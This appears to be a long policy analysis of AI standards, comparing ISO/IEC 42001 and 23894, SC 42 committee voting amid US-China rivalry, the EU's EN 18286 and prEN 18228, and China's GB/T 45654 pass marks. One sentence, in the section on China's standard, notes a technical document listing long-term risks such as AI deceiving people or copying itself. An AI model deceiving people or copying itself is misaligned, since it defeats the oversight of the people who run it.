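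iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a catalogue page, lists more consistent audits and clearer certificates among the benefits. It also mentions data quality, security, ethics, and verification and validation as risks that the assessment should address. For a CV screener, an auditor could ask for the employer's test plan, its results and evidence that someone acted on them. This is a useful check on an employer that says it tests its screener and doesn't. But it can't make up for a weak limit.

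The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Coglianese and Lazer think this probably gives private certifiers an incentive to be slightly more lenient than government inspectors. ISO/IEC 42006 can make a badly trained auditor less likely, but the client still pays the auditor.

#### How soon anyone could measure the effect

It is too early for a study of ISO/IEC 42001 like the ones on workplace injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues followed Danish workplaces for three years, and following AWS for that long after its certification would take until late 2027. Researchers would also need comparable records of failures at certified and uncertified companies. Denmark has a national register of accidents at work, but many applicants wrongly rejected by a CV screener will never find out.

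Until such a study exists, the older standards are the best guide, though possibly a poor one. Most employers notice when a worker breaks an arm and have some reason to prevent it, but they may not notice when they reject a good applicant, and they lose little if someone equally good gets the job. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, *M* is more likely to be negative, so planning alone should achieve less.

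### What buyers may read into a certificate

Process requirements could do harm if people mistook a certificate for proof that a system is safe. A hospital might skip its own tests of a certified supplier's scanner software, or a regulator might inspect the supplier less often. ISO/IEC 42001 does not present certification as proof of safety, but certified companies have a commercial reason to let customers believe it is.

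Marketing about ISO/IEC 42001 slightly encourages the belief that a certified AI system has passed a safety test. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, from a company that sells customer service software, tells buyers that certification shows the company has applied controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". Oracle describes an AI management system as essential to prevent AI from harming people inside and outside the company. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), a leaflet for its certification services, promises to help clients "build trust with regulators, customers and partners". None of the three companies says that a certified system has passed a safety test, but a hurried buyer could easily infer it.

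Some certifiers acknowledge the limits of these standards. DQS explains that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't by itself make a company compliant with the EU's AI Act. A speaker on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from the certifier LRQA, makes the equivalent point about OHSAS 18001, which doesn't require any particular level of safety at work.

A buyer may still be right to treat the certificate as a good sign. If safer companies are more likely to get certified, a customer who prefers certified suppliers will end up with safer ones on average, even if the certificate changed nothing. The Danish workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents before they were certified, and a company choosing a contractor could have used that information. Viswanathan and colleagues likewise consider OHSAS 18001 a credible indicator of better average safety.

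An average is much less useful to someone buying a particular AI system, because the certificate doesn't show which limits the supplier chose. The Mexican study also shows that companies in trouble sometimes have the strongest reason to get certified. A regulator that relied on the certificate to decide whom to inspect could miss those companies. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for the supplier's risk criteria and test results, but a small customer may have trouble getting them from a large supplier.

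### Combining planning with limits

The American food rules combine process requirements with limits. The Department of Agriculture requires each meat plant to plan, and it also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* and sets performance standards for both. Coglianese and Lazer explain that tests alone wouldn't be enough, because inspectors can sample only a little of the meat and some of it leaves the plant before the results come back. Planning helps cover those gaps, and testing can reveal problems at a plant whose written plan seems adequate.

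After the reform, *Salmonella* became roughly 10% to 60% less common in the meat the department sampled, depending on the product. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. It also can't separate the effect of planning from that of the limits, so it doesn't support the claim that planning alone is enough.

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that a government set the limits for meat, and that governments can do the same for AI. This is a sensible division of labour, though it works only where a government has set a limit. It makes particular sense for questions such as discrimination, because a vote among national standards bodies is a strange way to decide what a society should tolerate.

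SC 42 probably lost little by leaving out a numerical limit on rare failures of highly capable systems, because nobody could have tested it. A limit for CV screeners would have been testable, and employers could still have used ISO/IEC 42001 to decide how to meet it.

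## Whether the rival states oppose each other in the committee

If rivalry explains why SC 42 hasn't set an error limit for CV screeners, the rivals must disagree inside the committee about what its documents should contain. Hostility between the United States and China over chips doesn't show that they do, because the specialists who write the drafts may still work well together.

### Experts who cooperate and governments that don't

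The most direct study of this question, *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023), found that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational bodies. It also found that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical AI standards in international organisations.

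She explains the difference by three variables: who the organisation's members are, what issues they are trying to settle, and what "game" they are playing, which in game theory terms means what each side gains or loses by agreeing. For example, suppose two countries each favour a different test method. A common standard is worth 3 to a country if it uses that country's own method and 2 if it uses the other's, and having no standard is worth 0. Each would rather accept the other's method than have no standard. But if the other side's text is an ethical rule that a country values at −1, that country will refuse it.

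von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary, and in the contrast she describes, the three variables change together. Experts deal with technical issues in one kind of organisation, and governments deal with ethical issues in another. This makes it hard to predict what experts will do when a technical committee takes up an ethical question, and a safety limit is partly such a question. Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* points out that AI standards mix technical matters with broader social ones, unlike a standard for a mechanical part.

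The finding is also compatible with dilution. American and Chinese experts may cooperate because they work on methods of measurement and do not set limits. Their cooperation therefore counts against the rivalry argument only if it concerns something that could have divided them.

### Whether the cooperation survived 2025

The study came out in September 2023, and relations have changed since. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin report in *Strategic technology competition revisited* (2025) that Chinese proposals have met more scepticism in international standards bodies since the trade war began in 2018. They also think the recent American turn away from a rules-based order gives China an opening, because other countries now find the choice between American and Chinese standards less clear-cut. China's government has also directed more of its multilateral standards work at developing countries, for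 example through the BRICS group.

That strategy could matter in SC 42, where each country has one vote and about a third of the participating countries are developing ones. But Zhu and colleagues mainly analyse Chinese policy documents, which are better evidence of what the government wants than of how its experts behave in a working group.

The two countries still attend the same meetings. SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, met in Chengdu in November 2025, and the attendance list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) includes China, the United States, Russia and Iran. SESEC, a project that places a European standards expert in China, reports in *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* that Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of a new Chinese-chaired subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces. The subcommittee set up a group to clarify its scope. The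 account is based on a Chinese source and mostly lists China's achievements at the meeting, so it may leave out other disputes.

Attendance is weak evidence of cooperation. SC 42's project on measuring the performance of classifiers and similar systems is stronger evidence. It began in 2024 with a Chinese and an American co-editor and reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, more than a year into the second Trump administration. Von Ingersleben-Seip's finding seems to have held up, at least on measurement.

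### Objections at the 2024 plenaries

The resolutions from SC 42's two plenaries in 2024, which India's standards body has posted, name the countries that objected or abstained. Only one of 34 resolutions drew an objection in Seoul in April, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, while nine of 34 did in Versailles in October.

The nine resolutions at Versailles drew 16 objections. The United Kingdom made six, the United States four, Australia and Germany two each, and France and Japan one each. China made none and didn't abstain on anything at either meeting.

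Six of the nine concerned new projects. The table lists them along with the one from Seoul. The last column is based on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's September 2025 plan and on later project records.

| Proposed project | Country of proposed editor | Objections | Abstentions | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland | Registered project, February 2026 |
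| Reliability assessment | India | Australia, UK, US | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg | Working draft, May 2026 |
| Description of machine learning models | China | UK, US | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden | In the 2025 plan |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, UK | Australia, Brazil | Not named in the 2025 plan |
| Removing identities from training data | India | US | Brazil | Not named in the 2025 plan |
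| Overview of data profiles | Korea | France | None | In the 2025 plan |
| Lightweight AI systems (Seoul) | Korea | US | None | In the 2025 plan |

The other three resolutions dealt with timetables. The United Kingdom objected to giving two projects more time, one with a German editor and one with a Canadian editor. Japan objected to a longer schedule for a report with a Japanese co-editor on AI in health care.

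The voting doesn't look much like a contest between the United States and China. The United States objected to one proposal with a Chinese editor and three with Indian editors, and China didn't retaliate. The EU countries didn't act as a bloc either. Among them, only Germany objected to the project on generative AI output, and only Austria and Luxembourg abstained. Only France objected to the overview of data profiles.

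There was also an early worry that China would shape the ethical content of the committee's work. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, written soon after SC 42's first meeting in Beijing, warned that Chinese influence could weaken the voice of independent civil society. At Versailles, the proposal on ethical implications had a Korean editor, and the objections came from Germany and the United Kingdom.

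#### A possible bias against some proposers

Some of the evidence is more favourable to the rivalry argument. Only two countries objected to the Chinese-led proposal, but seven abstained, so nine withheld their support, more than for any other proposal at either meeting. That fits the scepticism Zhu and colleagues describe, although eight countries withheld support from the Indian proposal on generative AI output.

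Only Western countries objected to new projects, and all the projects they objected to had Asian editors. Across the two meetings, SC 42 agreed to hold ballots on ten proposed projects. Six drew objections, and their editors came from India, Korea or China. The editors of the other four were from Germany, Japan and the OECD, plus the Chinese-American pair. Perhaps Western national bodies are slower to support projects from countries with less influence in the committee. Ten proposals are too few to be confident of this, especially since every new project at Versailles had an Asian editor, which left no Western one for comparison.

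Even if the bias is real, it doesn't match the usual account of great-power rivalry. Korea is an American ally. India received eight of the 13 objections to new projects at Versailles, but it is not one of the three powers whose disagreements are supposed to have weakened the standards.

#### What might have motivated the objections

The resolutions don't include reasons, so motives can only be inferred. Overlap with existing work is one likely reason. At Seoul, SC 42 opposed another subcommittee's proposal for a standard on testing machine learning because it overlapped significantly with a document already under way. The same objection could be made against the Indian proposal on reliability, because ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, already lists reliability as a characteristic.

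Workload is another possible reason for the objections. The 2025 plan describes the difficulty of starting new projects while finishing existing ones, and mentions fatigue from too many calls. The United Kingdom's six objections would fit this explanation, since four were to new work and two were to delays. One of those delays was to ISO/IEC 25059. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) lists its schedule as growing from 24 months to 36.

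The treatment of two Indian proposals also suggests that the United States didn't object to them mainly because of their origin. At Seoul, members unanimously registered the projects on reliability and on removing identities from training data as preliminary work, which lets experts explore an idea before the committee commits to it. The United States objected to both in October, when the next step was a ballot. Everyone had known since April that the proposals were India's. Since then, the amount of work the committee would be taking on had grown, though members had also seen fuller outlines.

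#### Silence in the plenary and votes in a ballot

China's lack of objections is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country can let a proposal go to a ballot without complaint and then vote against it. In Seoul, for example, members unanimously agreed to hold ballots on health care terminology and on performance measurement. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, India then voted against the first and abstained on the second.

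India also voted against projects on lightweight AI and on efficient model training. It opposed three of the six new projects for which its agenda lists a vote, and all three still appear in SC 42's 2025 plan. Voting against new projects seems fairly ordinary, even for a country outside the supposed rivalry. China may have voted no in the same ballots, but the plenary resolutions wouldn't show it.

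The resolutions also cover only a limited period and range of disputes. Both meetings took place before the policy changes of 2025, and the objections were about which projects to start and how long to give them. Nobody objected when SC 42 split its functional safety project into three parts at Seoul or changed the scope of its logging standard at Versailles. Disputes over the wording of a safety clause would normally come up in the working groups instead.

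### What the proposals would have measured

Two of the Indian proposals matter here because a committee needs ways to measure results before it can set limits. If the United States and its allies opposed all work on measurement, that would suggest they feared the limits that might follow.

The reliability project concerns the probability that an AI system will run for a given time without failing. If a system fails on average once per 1,000 hours, at a constant rate, the probability that it will run for 100 hours without failing is e^(−100/1000), or about 90%. A hospital might find that far too low and the maker of a music app might find it satisfactory, but the project would help both calculate the figure in the same way.

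The project was never meant to set an acceptable reliability figure. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outline for Form 4*, the document proposing the project, reliability assessment doesn't determine whether an output is correct, fair or safe. The Bureau's minutes record that when a member of the Indian committee suggested the broader phrase "reliability assessment framework", the proposal's leader, C. Anantaram, replied that the aim was only to provide methods and mechanisms. So the proposer left out a limit from the start, and the text already had none when the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia objected to it.

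The project on generative AI had a similar history. It began as a study of guidance for generative AI applications, and by September 2024 the Indian experts had narrowed it to the quality of the data these applications output. The project is meant to produce an International Standard with guidance on measuring that quality.

The April proposal on performance measurement shows that the objectors weren't against measurement as such. It covers error rates and similar measures, which a regulator could easily turn into limits. A working group with a Chinese convenor put it forward, and nobody objected, including the United States and the United Kingdom. However, the proposal was easier to accept because it built on TS 4213, so members knew roughly what they would get.

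### What became of the proposals

None of the objections stopped a resolution. After Versailles, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) listed six new projects that members would soon vote on, five of which had drawn objections. The ballot on reliability opened on 4 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25570*. The ballot on generative AI output opened a week later, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590*.

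Both passed. According to project pages from DIN, the German national body, the reliability project started on 12 February 2025 and the generative AI project on 17 February. The objections don't seem to have narrowed either one. The reliability project had the same scope, word for word, in November 2024 and in the May 2026 entry on *ISO/IEC WD TS 25570*, a page from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25590* likewise gives the generative AI project the scope it had when its ballot opened. Matching scopes don't guarantee matching texts, but they mean that the objectors didn't get the subject narrowed as a condition of going ahead.

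Progress has been slow. The reliability project entered a working draft stage on 27 May 2026, more than 15 months after it began. The performance measurement project reached the enquiry stage two days later, but it had started about half a year before the reliability project and built on an existing document, so its lead isn't good evidence that opponents were holding the reliability project back. The generative AI project was still at the first step of the preparatory stage in February 2026.

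The Chinese-led project on describing models is among the new areas of work in the 2025 plan, so it too passed despite American and British opposition. It is less clear what happened to the proposals on ethical implications and on removing identities from training data. The plan doesn't name them, but it also omits the reliability project, which certainly exists.

In these cases, objections from large states and their allies had little visible effect. An objection to starting a project is fairly easy to override, because countries that aren't interested can leave the work to others. The chair might hesitate longer before overriding an objection to a limit, because countries may care more about a requirement that their own companies would have to meet.

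### Who leads the groups and edits the drafts

A country can also influence a text through the people who organise the work. A convenor runs a working group's meetings and judges when its experts agree, and a project editor puts their decisions into words. Both are supposed to act neutrally, but an editor who writes each new version of a clause has more opportunities to shape it than the experts who comment on it.

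The table counts the convenors SC 42 has appointed to its own working groups and to those it runs jointly with other committees, as of September 2025. It also counts the 27 editor posts SC 42 renewed at Versailles, which are a large sample of all its editor posts.

| Country | Convenors, 2025 | Editor posts renewed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 |
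| United States | 1 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| Korea | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Australia | 0 | 1 |
| Austria | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | 0 | 1 |

The United States and China together have two of the 11 convenors and four of the 27 editor posts. The United States also supplies the chair and the committee manager, so it has more influence than the table shows, especially over when a draft has enough support to move on. EU countries have five convenors and seven editor posts. Ireland alone has more convenors than the United States and China combined. In 2025 it took over the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 from Canada.

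Each country also has an organisation at home that prepares its positions. China's counterpart to SC 42 has its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). A vice-president of the institute led the Chinese delegation in Chengdu. If the Chinese government wanted to direct the delegates, it could easily do so through the institute.

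A convenor's nationality is still a poor guide to how a working group will behave. The working group on data, which has an American convenor, recommended the Chinese-led project on describing models, and the American delegation then objected to it. The group's experts had presumably agreed enough to send the project on, while the national body had a different view. Von Ingersleben-Seip's study would lead one to expect this kind of gap between experts and official positions, although here it appeared within a single committee.

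The rival states also cooperate on at least one subject close to safety. TS 8200, the specification on whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it, has a Chinese editor. At Seoul, SC 42 unanimously agreed that a new document on human oversight, with a Japanese editor, would build on TS 8200. But the new document will contain guidance rather than requirements, so members could agree to it without settling how quickly a person must be able to take over.

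## Comparison with standards written under other conditions

SC 42's members may have clashed so little in 2024 because nobody had proposed a limit worth contesting. Other committees' standards provide another way to test whether rivalry among the United States, China and the EU countries makes a text generic. If it does, standards written without that rivalry should be more demanding, and standards that the rivals vote on together should contain no hard limits.

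The European AI standards allow the closest comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, because they cover the same subjects and neither the United States nor China had a vote on them. The comparison is inexact because no two standards differ only in who voted.

### Why Europe wrote its own AI standards

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, with members in 34 countries. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. Following such a standard brings a legal presumption of compliance only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal.

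Europe prefers to use international standards where it can. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requested a new standard on quality management because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match what the AI Act requires.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had examined the international texts in detail. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that they partly covered the Act's requirements. Its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, explains the gaps, chiefly that ISO/IEC standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. This criticism applies better to ISO/IEC 23894 than to ISO/IEC 42001, which also covers consequences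 for individuals.

Another objection in the brief is that the international texts deal with how an organisation behaves and too little with the product it sells. Many of them don't cover generative AI. ISO/IEC 23894 was ruled out, however good its advice was, because a document that contains only guidance can't support a presumption of compliance.

These complaints do not include the lack of numerical limits. The brief says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It mainly calls for rules that make providers choose suitable thresholds and show that they are suitable. The Joint Research Centre did not have to satisfy the US or Chinese governments, yet it still expected providers to set most of the thresholds themselves.

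JTC 21 decided to work separately from ISO/IEC on the most sensitive subjects, risk management and trustworthiness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop these standards jointly, citing the European context. Agreement was still hard to reach, even though neither the United States nor China had a vote. The Joint Research Centre describes disputes over new projects and their scope that tested the committee's decision-making and caused delays.

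### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard for quality management under the AI Act.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Aim | Responsible AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
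| Legal duties | Commitment in the AI policy to meet applicable requirements | Clauses on identifying legal requirements and planning how to comply |
| Risks to people | Organisation assesses them against its own criteria | Explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Testing | A control that the organisation can exclude if it justifies this | A clause in the main text |
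| After release | Controls on monitoring and communicating incidents, also open to exclusion | Clauses on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents |
| Suppliers | Controls in Annex A | A clause in the main text |
| Limit on a system's errors | None | No clause devoted to one |

The European standard, EN 18286, gives a company much less freedom to decide which requirements apply to it. It covers testing, monitoring and suppliers in its main clauses rather than in a list of controls that a company can exclude. It also equates quality with meeting all the AI Act's requirements for providers, so a company can't conform simply by following a policy it wrote for itself.

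But a standard that defines quality as legal compliance is only as strict as the law. Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, and to test its system against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand. In passing the Act, the European Parliament and the EU governments also left open how many qualified applicants a CV screener may reject. A quality management standard is unlikely to set a limit that neither the Act nor the risk management standard sets.

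EN 18286 also departs from the template that ISO prescribes for management system standards. It has a clause called "Product realization", a heading also used in ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. An annex matches EN 18286's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to the latter can reuse some of its work.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and prEN 18228

The risk management texts differ more. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), is still a draft.

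| Subject | ISO/IEC 23894 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance only | Requirements, with some guidance |
| Users | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the organisation | People whose health, safety or rights the system could affect |
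| Criteria for acceptable risk | Advice on choosing them | Provider must set objective criteria, for single risks and for all remaining risk together |
| Testing | Nothing compulsory | Clause on test plans, tests in real-world conditions and reports |
| Choice of precautions | Left to the organisation | Hierarchy of risk controls |
| Acceptable level of risk | None given | None given |

In product safety, a hierarchy of controls usually means removing a hazard through design where possible, then adding protection, and using warnings only for the risk that remains. Under this hierarchy, a developer that could fix a fault in a CV screener by retraining the model would find it hard to justify only warning recruiters in the manual.

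If this developer decides that wrongly rejecting 20% of qualified applicants is acceptable, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could hardly object. The European draft, however, requires the provider to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing screeners reject only 2%, an assessor could reasonably ask why 20% is good enough. But if every product on the market rejects 12%, a provider could probably defend 12%, because the limit depends on what the industry has already achieved.

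The draft requires objective criteria but, according to its scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope's wording is almost identical to a sentence in the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". The European drafters seem to have adopted an established approach to product safety. ISO 14971 has to cover both thermometers and pacemakers, and it leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer even though a faulty device can kill.

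American and Chinese votes can't explain why prEN 18228 lacks limits. Neither can ISO's ban on performance levels in management system standards, because the draft covers product risks. The breadth of the subject, the difficulty of measurement and the interests of companies remain possible causes. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026), a study of the Commission's influence on these committees, notes that JTC 21's more than 1,000 experts include many from large technology companies.

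The two committees aren't fully independent, which weakens the comparison. Some people sit on both, and Hennessy and Mügge count about 20 SC 42 standards that overlap with JTC 21's programme. European members may have absorbed habits from the international committee. They also disagree among themselves, and an annex to prEN 18228 has a section on variation in how fundamental rights are protected.

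### Adoption in Europe and the dispute over consensus

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the EU AI Act. The Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had listed it, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, so it now carries the presumption of compliance.

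The risk management standard is well behind. CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18228 out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as its expected publication date. Germany was collecting public comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The final text could still change, though a committee would rarely add numerical limits so late to a document whose scope excludes them.

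Europe has also adopted the international texts. ISO/IEC 23894 became a European Standard in February 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC (2024). The enquiry for ISO/IEC 42001 opened in November 2025, according to ISO/IEC's project record, and approval followed in March 2026. Under the foreword to EN ISO/IEC 42001, members had to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones by September 2026. A German company can thus hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers and follow EN 18286 for the AI Act.

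When the Europeans voted among themselves, they accepted ISO/IEC 42001 without changing a word. This weakens the idea that they had wanted a much stricter standard and lost. But they gave up little by adopting it, since they were writing a separate text for the law.

Critics say that Brussels got its own texts by overriding consensus. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the late AI standards by having small drafting groups finish them and by allowing a draft to be published after a positive enquiry, without a second vote. Peter F Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, calls this an abandonment of consensus under pressure from the Commission. He reports that the international committee paused parallel work with Europe in response, and that American participants supported the pause. He also mentions the complaint that it is unfair for European bodies to vote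 in both committees while other countries have no vote on European standards that affect their companies.

Brown's article is an opinion piece that relies partly on private remarks by unnamed officials, but there is other evidence of pressure. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The European Commission says its officials attend JTC 21's meetings without drafting the standards. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways, especially in discussions of fundamental rights. Their ten interviews were off the record, so other researchers can't check them. The European Ombudsman has also raised concerns about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

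Speed is likely to remain a priority, since the Commission proposed in October 2026 to make European standard-setting faster in general, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

If the critics are right, the European case counts more heavily against the rivalry argument. Fewer people had to agree, the United States and China had no vote, and the draft that came out seven months after the change of rules still did not specify an acceptable level of risk. But the pause in joint work is a sign of conflict between Europe and the United States, though that conflict seems to have affected which committee wrote the standards more than whether they contained limits.

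### China's pass marks for generative AI

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the kind of numbers that the international and European texts leave out. Its committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, prepared it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. A provider must test its training data and its service's answers, with these minimum samples and pass marks:

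| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

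Whether these are safety limits depends on what makes an answer unacceptable. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight violations of "socialist core values". These include inciting the overthrow of the state, damaging the national image and promoting separatism, but also promoting terrorism and violence. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services.

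The tests of refusal draw on the first two groups, so they mostly measure whether a chatbot stays within permitted speech. The limit on refusals prevents a provider from passing by refusing every question about Chinese politics or history, so the provider has to train its model to give approved answers to many of them.

The 90% mark gives weak protection against some ordinary safety risks. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions. If the provider spreads 2,000 questions evenly across the 31 risks, each risk gets about 65, or about 3% of the test. A chatbot could give a harmful answer to every health question and still pass comfortably, because the standard allows 10% of all answers to be unacceptable.

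The Chinese standard shows that a committee can set pass marks for generative AI even though the tests are immature. It also fits the prediction that a country writing alone will be more demanding, but other differences may also explain its strictness. Chinese regulators use the standard when they decide whether to register a public chatbot, so it works much like a licence test. One government can also settle what counts as an acceptable answer. An international committee couldn't agree on that for political speech, even if it could agree on an acceptable error rate for a CV screener.

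In February 2024, TC260 issued the standard's predecessor, a technical document. In it, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as AI deceiving people or copying itself, but set no pass mark for either. This suggests that some limits are hard to set even for a single country. China, like Europe, has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard.

### ISO 14001 and the EU's environmental scheme

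The first edition of ISO 14001 came out in 1996, long before the United States and China were competing over technology standards. It set no levels of environmental performance. According to its introduction, two organisations doing similar work could both conform while performing differently. The same is true of the two employers under ISO/IEC 42001.

The main disagreement was between Americans and Europeans. The European Community had adopted a voluntary scheme, the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), in 1993, and European delegates wanted an international standard close enough to EMAS that companies could use one system for both. The American delegation, in which industry was prominent, opposed compulsory public reports on environmental performance. It also wanted auditors to examine the management system rather than the company's environmental results. American companies feared that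 regulators and opponents in court would use published audit findings against them.

ISO 14001 largely followed the American position. It required a company to publish its environmental policy, but let it decide whether to tell outsiders about its significant environmental effects. EMAS required a public statement with figures on pollution, waste and resource use, which an independent verifier had to check. EMAS also required companies to aim to reduce their impact to the level achievable with the best available technology, as far as this was economically viable.

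So a text can lose demanding provisions in a dispute among allies. This is good evidence that consensus favours the reluctant party, and it suggests that differences in law can matter as much as geopolitical rivalry. An American company had more to fear than a European one from publishing its audit results because it was more likely to be sued over them.

EMAS differs from ISO 14001 in how it was adopted as well as in its membership. EU governments adopted it as a regulation, so they didn't need a standards committee to agree. Industry still won some concessions. After it objected, for example, the Commission dropped an early plan to make environmental audits compulsory for some companies. EMAS doesn't set a common numerical limit for emissions, because other environmental laws do that.

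EMAS is stricter than ISO 14001 and has far fewer users, with about 4,000 registered organisations compared with several hundred thousand ISO 14001 certificates worldwide. Strictness doesn't explain the whole gap, because EMAS is mainly European, but the gap shows why a committee might prefer a milder text even if it could get a stricter one through a vote. In 2001, the EU built the requirements of ISO 14001 into EMAS and kept its own additions.

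### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the clearest evidence that rivals can agree on numbers. Each of its four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels, sets one range of failure rates for functions that run continuously and another for functions needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Chance of failure when needed, occasional use |
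|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The United States, China, Russia and the European countries all have votes in the IEC, and China later adopted the standard as GB/T 20438. The first edition appeared between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010, when relations between the United States and China were much better than they are now. The case therefore shows that a worldwide vote can produce numerical targets, but not that it could do so today.

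IEC 61508 also leaves it to the owner, a regulator or a more specific standard to decide how often an accident is tolerable. The standard defines the levels, but the level a system needs depends on that decision. Suppose pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a shutdown system is the only protection. If the owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the system may fail on only one in 2,000 of those occasions, which calls for level 3. If the owner will tolerate one in 2,000 years, the system may fail on one in 200, and level 2 is enough.

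The targets work best for random hardware failures. A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar valves. A software fault, however, is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore handles software mainly by recommending design and testing methods, with stricter recommendations at higher levels. An AI model is closer to software than to a valve. The most successful standard with numerical safety grades thus relies on process for the part that most resembles AI, which supports the explanation based on measurement.

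### Ciphers and the rejection of Simon and Speck

SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for information security, publishes standards that specify ciphers exactly, even though encryption should be a hard subject for rival states, whose intelligence agencies try to read each other's messages. ISO/IEC 18033-3 includes AES, the US government's standard cipher, which encrypts data in 128-bit blocks and puts each block through 10, 12 or 14 rounds of scrambling, depending on key length. The standard also includes Camellia from Japan and SEED from Korea. A 2021 amendment added China's SM4, which uses 32 rounds.

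Encryption standards have to be precise, because two devices whose encryption differs in one step can't read each other's messages. Agreement is also easy to reach because the standard lists several ciphers, so an American bank can keep using AES after the committee adds SM4. Neither condition would hold for a maximum error rate for CV-screening software. A standard without one would still be usable, and a company that exceeded the limit would have no listed alternative to choose.

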